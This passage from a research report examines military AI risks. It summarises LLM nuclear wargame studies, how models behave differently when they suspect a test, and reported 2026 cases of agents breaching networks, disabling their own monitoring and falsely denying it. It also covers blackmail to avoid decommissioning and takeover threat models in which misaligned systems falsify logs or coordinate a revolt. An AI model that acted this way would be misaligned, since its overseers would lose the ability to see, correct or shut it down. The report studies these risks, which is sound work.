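At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle level, which included nuclear threats, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements in 70% of cases. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adapt to it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait".

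GPT-5.2 behaved differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually showed restraint, its opponents took advantage, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175, the level at which a country moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games compared with all six without one.

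In one of these games, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns showing restraint and making threats it did not carry out, so Gemini expected a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had announced the same level of attack that it chose on that turn, so it may have acted out of desperation, even though the episode looks like a planned deception.

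Payne had the models write their reasoning before choosing so that the reasoning could influence the choice, but this doesn't guarantee that it did. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its restraint was making it lose, then showed more restraint. On one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

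Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that restraint. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Whatever the cause, a model that seems peaceful in a test without time pressure may act differently under the deadlines common in war.

### The rules favoured escalation

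A sensible player might have concluded from the rules of Payne's game that it should escalate. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession usually meant losing ground. A large enough lead won the game outright, and neither side earned anything by sparing lives. The models could not see the score assigned to each option, but they could see from earlier turns what had worked.

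The instructions in some scenarios also came close to recommending nuclear war. In the first-strike crisis, Payne told each model that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they had to consider all options. Both scenarios also had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to these instructions as much as to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. A scenario about mineral deposits is better evidence for his view, because its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of tactical nuclear use in both of its games in that scenario, but two games are too few to settle the matter.

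*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that wargames played by AI models should not be treated as a guide to how a nuclear crisis between people would go, because militaries use wargames to study human judgement and a game without people cannot do that. Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated, given the writing that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from those doubts.

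This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. If it is right, a model that learned about nuclear strategy from public threats might give bad military advice. It might overestimate how ready an enemy is to carry out its threats, and recommend a response to an attack that the enemy was not going to make.

### One model, very different results

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's games with newer models, but two experiments from August 2026 tested related questions, and both included GPT-5.2.

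In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last turn of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

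| Experiment | Decision | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against an opponent that can retaliate | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but with a final turn | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | One choice, with certain victory for launching | Launched in 100% of English-language runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options, with no game to win | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

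Part of the difference arises because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. If two players each had a 2% chance of using them on every turn, at least one would do so in almost half of all 16-turn games, about the average length in Payne's tournament. The gap between the last two rows came from the situation and the instructions, not the number of chances, since both experiments asked for a single decision. A military that told its planning software only to win ground would resemble Touchent's experiment more than that of Jensen and colleagues.

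The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

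The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear attacks much less often. They chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, but the team does not endorse using language models for nuclear decisions.

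Touchent found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. In the scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. So American and Japanese officers who asked one model about the same crisis might get different advice. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

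### When a model knows it is a test

Models may escalate in these wargames because they treat them as fiction. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same choice was a move in a game. Models may also treat a wargame as a safety test, which could make them more cautious than they would be in real use. The results could therefore be too alarming or too reassuring.

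Chupilkin (2026) measured the second effect in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He described 32 situations that differed in the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties, and economic cost. In half the runs he added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

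That sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and each of the 20 models' averages fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 once it was added. This was mainly because the chance of success mattered less, and the weight the models gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall.

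A military that tests a model in an obvious safety exercise could underestimate how aggressive the model would be in use, even if the model has no hidden goal. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. A person might also answer more carefully after hearing that a question was about human values.

### Why a misaligned system could pass military tests

*Off Target*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that misalignment will become a bigger obstacle to military AI as the technology improves. Its argument starts from the fact that a misaligned system can pass its tests. Researchers once trained an AI agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent got perfect results, but it had learned the wrong goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end.

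Better performance would not have fixed this, because a more capable agent would only have reached the wrong place faster. The same would be true of a targeting system that had learned to look for the wrong things. An unreliable system tends to make scattered errors, some of which it may correct, but a misaligned one can make many errors in the same direction.

Tests become still less informative if a model recognises them. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave badly when given a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the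 behaviour. This shows that a hidden fault can survive such training, but not that one is likely to arise by accident.

In the coin experiment, the fault appeared only when the researchers changed the course, and in war an enemy deliberately creates conditions that nobody tested. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its masters could influence models trained on them. There is some evidence that fiction in training data affects behaviour, but how much this matters for military systems is unknown.

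Standard safety training is also poorly suited to military work. AI companies have mostly tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force needs a model that withholds secrets from people without clearance, misleads the enemy and helps to kill some people but not others. It wants the model to deceive an opponent as well as Claude did in Payne's games, but never to deceive its own commander. That is harder to teach than plain honesty, because the right behaviour depends on who is asking and who has authorised what.

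A model that is allowed to deceive in some situations might start deceiving in others. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks became more likely to engage in sabotage and deception elsewhere. This bad behaviour spread much less when developers presented the cheating as acceptable during training. Military developers might get a similar benefit by stating explicitly when deception is allowed, though CNAS cites no test of this.

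Better models increase the pressure to give them more access. A system that analyses intelligence well is more useful if it can read more of it, a good planner is more useful if it is connected to the command network, and a system that breaks into computers is more useful if it has access to the open internet. Each restriction that an army lifts would have limited the damage from a fault that every test missed. CNAS worries most about models with strong hacking skills, which might copy themselves to computers that their operators cannot reach, and about models that help build their successors and might pass on their faults to them.

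The conclusion that a lack of trust will limit adoption seems too optimistic. A commander who distrusted a system would presumably withhold access, but a misaligned system can earn trust by performing well, and a rival's progress gives commanders a reason to lower their standards. Hegseth's acceptance of "imperfect alignment" suggests that the military may give systems more access before it has more evidence that they can be trusted. CNAS also acknowledges that there has been little research on whether models misbehave more often in military settings than in civilian ones, which leaves a gap in the argument.

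### Misbehaving agents in 2026

Until recently, much of the evidence of misalignment came from artificial experiments. In a June 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional company's email, and they regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being decommissioned. Critics reasonably called the scenario unrealistic. CNAS wrote in March 2026 that misbehaviour in real use had so far been less severe, although OpenAI's GPT-5 had sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done work it had not done.

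More serious cases have since come to light in real use. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

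OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behavior could be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. For an army, the motive would matter less than the fact that the people in charge could see less of what the system was doing.

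Tests have also caught problems before release. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI held back despite intense commercial competition, but the delay was only a matter of weeks, and a country losing a war might not be able to wait that long.

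Newer models have improved in some respects. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A commander might consider an unreported gap in a plan worse than a minor rule violation that the system admits.

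It is unclear how far to trust these improvements, because models increasingly raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in one alignment test. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's test (3.3%), even though Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test more often than other recent Claude models.

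### From civilian evidence to military use

None of these rates applies directly to an armed force. Anthropic deliberately weakened its test environment, so the 3.1% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would exceed its authority on a well-protected military network. Armed forces may also use versions with different training, instructions and tools. Those differences could make a system safer, for example by cutting it off from the internet, or more dangerous, if developers relaxed its reluctance to cause harm without replacing it with clear limits.

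The kind of failure is easier to generalize to military use than the rate. In several of the 2026 cases, an agent exceeded its authority, apparently while trying to complete a task. Military orders depend heavily on unstated limits. An officer ordered to find out what is on an enemy server knows the order doesn't permit disabling the server next to it. An agent that misses this distinction could start a confrontation without wanting power or disliking its operators.

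The other side would also have trouble recognising the mistake. Australia is an American ally, and it could accept that an American company's agent had broken into its network without hostile intent. If a US military agent broke into a Chinese command network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have little reason to believe that explanation. Payne built this problem into his games by letting only one side know that an escalation was an accident.

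The wargames show that a language model's military advice can change with a deadline, a stated goal, the language it reasons in, or simply when the model is asked again. An officer who has seen a model give sound advice in 50 exercises therefore has limited grounds for confidence in the 51st case if its conditions are new. The wargames do not establish that a model advising a military would recommend nuclear war, and the low rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found is evidence against it.

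Armed forces could learn more by testing the complete system they plan to use, with its real instructions, documents and tools, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. They could also run the same exercise with and without signs that it is a test, much as Chupilkin did. If the system behaved very differently in the two versions, they would know not to rely on its test results. If it behaved the same, that would be some reassurance, but only if the version without those signs was realistic enough to pass as real with a model that already treats almost every exercise as a possible test.

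## Could the power be taken back if an AI system went wrong?

Armed forces could probably switch off most of the AI systems they use today. But an army that switches off the software directing its drones in the middle of a war has to fight without it against an enemy still using its own. Whether people could take power back from a faulty system depends on whether the off switch works and on what would happen to them after they used it.

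### Why a state at war might keep a faulty system

Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center and had earlier led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). He said people might fail to turn off a dangerous AI because the AI might be able to stop them, or because they might lose too much by turning it off. He expected the second problem to arise much sooner. "It's very, very expensive to unilaterally disarm," he said, and a country that relies on a robot army cannot turn its robots off during an invasion just because they have started to behave strangely.

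Christiano thinks competition would also explain how the country got into this position. People would deploy systems they could not understand or control well, knowing that something might go wrong, because they believed others were being more reckless. Rivalry would therefore affect both the decision to field a system and the later decision to keep it. A government might field a system early, assuming it could always withdraw it, and find out during a war that it could not. In the two-state model, that government would have underestimated r, the expected loss from fielding an untested system.

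In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared large-scale delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees. At first the employer can dismiss them. Later nobody else is left to do the work, and eventually the employees are powerful enough to prevent being dismissed. By this account, an army would come to depend on its AI systems before they resisted, and could lose control through that dependence alone.

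Christiano told Patel that any particular story of this kind, including his own about a robot army, was very improbable. He still considered it his best guess at how things would go wrong if they did.

### What makes withdrawal expensive

To take work back from an AI system, an army needs people who can do it. In the exercises described earlier, a corps used Maven to do with 20 people what once took more than 2,000. A corps that relied on the software in this way and then lost it would have about 1% of the staff it needed. It could bring in others, but they would need to know the work, and people forget skills they do not practise.

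Taking the power back also requires working tools for the people who take over. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If the military has shut those systems down, it would have to restore the servers and data feeds before anyone could go back to the old methods. Existing plans also make it harder to go back. A campaign designed to strike 1,000 targets a day has aircraft, fuel and bombs scheduled for that pace, and slower targeting would disrupt those schedules.

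Software also tends to fail in many places at once. A broken camera grounds one drone, but a fault in a model that every unit uses is a reason to suspend that model everywhere. The Pentagon reduced this problem for office work on 31 August, when it added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An office that distrusts one model can now try another, but a targeting system designed around a single model is harder to change.

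Finally, an enemy that learns that an AI system has been suspended knows when to attack. A commander therefore has a reason to keep the fault secret, even from allies who use the same model and could be in the same danger.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The United States has already withdrawn one widely used model. In February 2026 Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. American forces still used Claude in the Iran campaign. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

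The Pentagon had planned to finish moving off Claude by the end of August. On 11 September officials were still moving classified work to other models and expected to be done by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, but *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) describes the delay of more than a month as unexplained.

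So a large military can remove a model that it has used in war, and here it took seven to eight months. But this was an orderly replacement after a political dispute, not an emergency. Nobody had found a dangerous fault in Claude, so the Pentagon could keep using it until the alternatives were ready. If Claude had been faulty, the Pentagon could presumably have cut off access within days, but it would then have had no replacement for months. It was also fortunate to have three other suppliers. If all the leading models had shared a flaw, it would have had nothing to switch to.

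### A suspect model in the middle of a campaign

Suppose an army is twenty days into an offensive, and one AI model assigns targets to its drones and artillery and schedules its supplies. An engineer notices that the model has changed some orders without logging the changes. The cause could be a trivial bug, enemy tampering or misalignment, and no test can determine which within a few days. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors could tell two Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement reveals a dangerous AI before it does harm.

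The commander has to choose between suspending the model and continuing to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspension would do 40 points of harm, because her staff will work slowly and the enemy may break through, and that a serious failure of the model would do 400. She should suspend the model if she thinks the chance of a serious failure is above 10%. In peacetime, suspension might do only 2 points of harm, which would lower her threshold to 0.5%. War has made it reasonable for her to accept twenty times as much risk from the same model. If her army had kept enough trained staff to reduce the wartime harm of suspension to 10 points, her threshold would be 2.5%.

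She may also be tempted to wait. The offensive should end in ten days, after which suspending the model would lose only 5 points. If the chance of a serious failure is 0.5% a day, it is about 5% over the ten days, an expected loss of about 20 points. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of about 25 points, which is better than losing 40 now. But if her superiors then extend the offensive by ten days, she has the same reason to wait again. If this happens until the model has run for 60 days, the total chance of a serious failure is about 26%, an expected loss of 104 points. Each decision to wait was sensible given when she expected the offensive to end, but together they led to a far larger expected loss than suspending the model at the start.

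Weeks without a failure might be reassuring. They would be good evidence against a random fault, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the system had a reason to behave well until the stakes were higher.

A real commander would have other options, such as letting the model schedule supplies but not choose targets, or having people check a sample of its orders. She would also have to consider the enemy. Christiano told Patel that interfering with a rival's AI would be a big part of any contest between AI systems, because an attacker with a copy of the AI can try a vast number of inputs until one makes it misbehave. An enemy who knew that she suspended suspect models could try to make a sound one look suspect.

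### Three kinds of disaster

The difficulty of switching off military AI could contribute to three different disasters, only one of which requires an AI system with aims of its own.

| Disaster | Do the systems do as they were told? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Flash war | Yes | Fast systems on both sides that may attack without approval |
| Misaligned systems keep or extend their power | No | Much more capable AI that runs a large part of the armed forces |
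| A few people seize power with machine forces | Yes, but by the wrong people | AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers |

### Flash war

In a flash war, opposing automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. If each side's system answers any attack with one that is 20% larger, and each reply takes two seconds, the 25th reply comes after 50 seconds and is about 95 times as large as the first attack.

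Whether an exchange grows depends on both systems. If one side answers each attack with a times the force and the other with b times, the exchange grows when a × b is greater than 1 and dies out when it is less. An exchange between a system that replies with 1.5 times the force and one that replies with 0.6 times will die out, since the product is 0.9, but an exchange between two copies of the first system will grow. A state cannot find out whether the pair is stable by testing only its own system, and its rival will not provide the other one for testing.

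The ratios may also change in a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders try to look tough in negotiations by programming their border drones with stricter rules. One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another boundary, and the chain of responses leads to a world war. The scenario assumes fleets of tens of millions of drones under almost complete AI control, far beyond anything that exists now.

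The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) puts the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume at almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), official investigators traced the fall to a single large order to sell stock-index contracts, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs. Later research concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Programs with similar strategies can destabilise a market by all selling at once in response to the same signal.

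A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash in the stock market, but it would also unfold more slowly. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no equivalent, because nobody can call a timeout. The market also recovered quickly, while the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out. Trades take milliseconds, but Scharre estimates that a missile salvo might take 20 minutes to arrive, that an exchange of salvos might last several hours, and that even a lightning invasion would take days. Leaders would have some time to talk to each other, though perhaps not before the first salvo.

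The main exception is cyberspace, where Scharre thinks a conflict could unfold in minutes. He also says there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, although leaders have often miscalculated. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a time when people made nearly all the decisions.

Keeping people in charge on one side might not be enough. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless all sides have a way to stop it. Whether one side can safely pause depends on how the other side's system responds. A system that only answers attacks will stop when the attacks stop, but one designed to exploit any weakness will treat a pause as a chance to attack again. Switching off your own system is a serious risk if you can't tell which kind you face.

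The greatest danger may come after the first few minutes. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a state that feared a quick defeat by faster machines might turn to nuclear weapons sooner, though automation could also buy leaders time. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that one side may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. A short exchange of fire between drones could therefore start an ordinary war in which people make the decisions.

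Even simple software could cause a flash war if both sides gave it enough weapons and let it attack without human approval. Automatic missile defences are already allowed to fire without it, but they shoot at incoming missiles rather than at the enemy's territory, so two of them cannot escalate against each other. The danger would grow if states gave the same freedom to systems that can strike back.

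### Systems that fail together

Misaligned systems might try to keep or expand their power, and Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explains why many could do so at the same time. He imagines a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and would fight any war. They also monitor each other, because people are too slow to do it. One rogue system would not be a serious problem, since the others would oppose it or alert people. Even a system that wanted power would do best to behave well while a takeover was impossible. But if a takeover became possible, it would become possible for all the systems at once, and their past good behaviour would be a poor guide to what they did next.

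Christiano compares this to a human revolt. An officer who wants to overthrow the government stays loyal if he expects to act alone, but may rebel if he expects others to join. A war could change those expectations, because people would find it harder to notice and correct problems. Suppose 100 AI systems help run an army. The army's staff could stop up to 60 rogue systems in peacetime, but only 20 during an offensive. A system that expected 30 others to rebel would obey in peacetime but might rebel during the offensive, even though its aims had not changed.

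Systems could also fail together without any such calculation if they share a flaw that appears only in unfamiliar conditions. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that several layers of AI safety techniques protect much better than one only if they fail under different conditions. Suppose a planning system, the program that monitors it and its backup each fail in 1% of battles. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one battle in a million. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared flaw, perhaps because they are versions of one model, all three will fail together in about one battle in a thousand.

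A misaligned system could also protect its position quietly. Christiano describes how an AI could earn good ratings dishonestly, such as by flattering the people who rate it, interfering with the tests of its code, writing false logs or taking over a server to hide its mistakes. If commanders judged a targeting system by reports of the damage it caused, it could alter the reports to improve its record, and it would then keep its power because nobody could see a reason to remove it.

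Punishing such behaviour in training may not cure it. Suppose engineers catch a supply system reporting ammunition that does not exist, and retrain it. It might learn to report honestly, or to lie only about depots that nobody inspects, and it would pass the next inspection either way. Christiano says it is unclear which lesson a system would learn. He fears that, in the worst case, correcting small failures would teach systems to attempt only large ones.

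Christiano thinks keeping AI out of weapons would not remove this danger. He told Patel that if people did so while AI kept improving, an AI that escaped their control could still automate its own forces, perhaps with the help of people it had persuaded, deceived or threatened. It would then have a growing advantage over opponents who still relied on human soldiers. This is an argument for preventing escapes as much as for arming early, since the AI weapons of a state that had armed early might also turn against it.

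In the talk, Christiano gave his conclusions a probability of "tens of percent" and thought it "very plausible" that evidence would show the worry to be unfounded. If the problem was real, he expected laboratories to find fairly clear examples of it before any catastrophe. He thought that if every deep-learning system had turned against people in 2023, people would probably have been fine.

That last judgement is less certain now that AI agents have broken into outside networks and weakened their own monitoring, but armed forces still depend on people for most of what they do. The systems might also fail to cooperate, because they would need compatible aims and each would have to predict what the others would do without revealing its intentions to a system loyal to its operators. Copies of a single model might do this more easily than systems from rival companies, which is another reason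 not to use one model everywhere.

### Coups with obedient machines

An AI system that obeys its commander perfectly can still be dangerous if the commander turns against the country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers to follow him, and they may refuse. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that some dictatorships have fallen because troops would not fire on protesters who were their families and neighbours. That safeguard could be lost if machines replaced the soldiers.

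Forethought describes four ways in which someone could stage a coup with military AI:

- A head of state could insist that machines obey him personally, or rushed designers could fail to specify what a machine should do when his orders conflict with the law.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that survives the military's tests.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of many machines at once, especially if they shared software.
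- A small group could use AI to design and build its own force before anyone noticed.

Someone plotting a coup would not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Forethought expects war, or the threat of it, to raise the risk of a coup because a military that fears defeat may deploy machines without checking whom they will obey. The danger of a coup would seem speculative compared with the danger from an enemy at the border.

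An off switch gives little protection against a coup, because the people planning it may control the switch. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and dividing command so that no one person controls enough machines to seize power. It also recommends that machines refuse illegal orders, sometimes even when a commander insists that they are legal. This could make AI harder to control, because a misaligned machine could refuse legitimate orders too. One partial solution would be to let machines refuse an order to attack but never an order to stop. A general could then switch off machines that refused to join a coup, but could not make them fight for him.

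Forethought says all of this would require AI far more capable than existed in April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but no armed force has machines that can replace infantry in large numbers. Scharre agrees that automation would let rulers manage with fewer people, but he wants a more specific account of how one person or an AI would carry out a coup. He worries more about people or AI systems gaining political power through companies or by manipulating the information everyone relies on.

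### Would fuel, backups and early warnings be enough?

Most military AI today is narrow and has obvious physical limits. A loitering munition can attack only one wrong target, and a larger drone has to land when its fuel runs low. People then have to refuel, load and repair it, and they can refuse. These limits are a good reason not to worry that today's drones will rebel, but they do not apply to software that assigns targets or schedules fuel deliveries, because people routinely carry out its instructions. Nor would they prevent a flash war, because weapons that were already loaded could do the damage.

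Armed forces also prepare for broken equipment. They keep reserves, train people to work without satellite navigation and separate their most important networks from the internet. The removal of Claude suggests that they can also replace a model if they have time. But a backup is useful only if people practise with it, and a busy headquarters would rather use those hours on the main system. Separate networks can stop an intruder or a rogue program from spreading, but copies of one model can still make the same mistake on each network because they can share a flaw without communicating.

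Backups would help most against unreliable software and least against a coup, since a plotter could control them too. They would also let the commander in the earlier example suspend her model on a much weaker suspicion, without first knowing whether it was broken, captured or misaligned.

Small failures may also give warning before a large one, which is probably the best reason for optimism. Christiano partly shares this optimism. He says that if a system did something strange to one server, its owners would have excellent evidence of a problem, provided they looked for the cause instead of just training the system not to do it again. He doubts they always would. He predicted that developers would not give up on language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

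War would make it harder to learn from a warning. Commanders need the system back in service, so investigators might not get the logs, time and access to the people involved that they need. Central Command shared its findings from interviews about the Minab strike with only a handful of officers, so if a model had caused the mistake, most of the officers using it would not have found out. The supplier might understand the fault sooner, but under Trump's June memorandum no supplier may be able to disable the system.

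Peacetime incidents are more useful as warnings than wartime ones, but they may not reveal every danger. Two rival drone fleets could patrol safely for years and still set off a flash war if a crisis was the first time both had permission to fire.

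## What could weaken the incentive to deploy early?

A state at war will hesitate to switch off a faulty AI system, so the easiest time to limit the system's power is before fielding it. A limit can work by reducing the gain from fielding first, the fear of being left behind, the chance of war, or the danger of the system itself. A government can make its own systems safer whatever its rival does, but its fear of being left behind is harder to reduce because it needs some reason to believe the rival is holding back too.

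### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

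Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough to wage autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection was about the danger of the system, so a better model might one day make it out of date. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

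The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but would accept no limits except those in US law. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei was not elected. An officer also cannot stop an operation to consult a software company. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

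This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it does not show that existing law sets suitable limits. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so "all lawful uses" covers most weapons the Pentagon might want. A developer's warning that its model is not ready is also useful evidence, even if the government thinks the developer should have no veto. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

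### The blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic.

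The first law Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael justified the label in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what users asked it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The company's two limits were therefore only contractual promises. Anthropic could not have enforced them technically, and might not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

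The Pentagon soon limited the ban to work on defence contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for civilian clients, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The deadline for removal moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. An April version of the order also dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could ask to keep Claude for longer if they had no viable alternative. Some contractors found it difficult even to list where they used Claude, because a program bought from one company may rely on Claude through another.

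### Two courts, two answers

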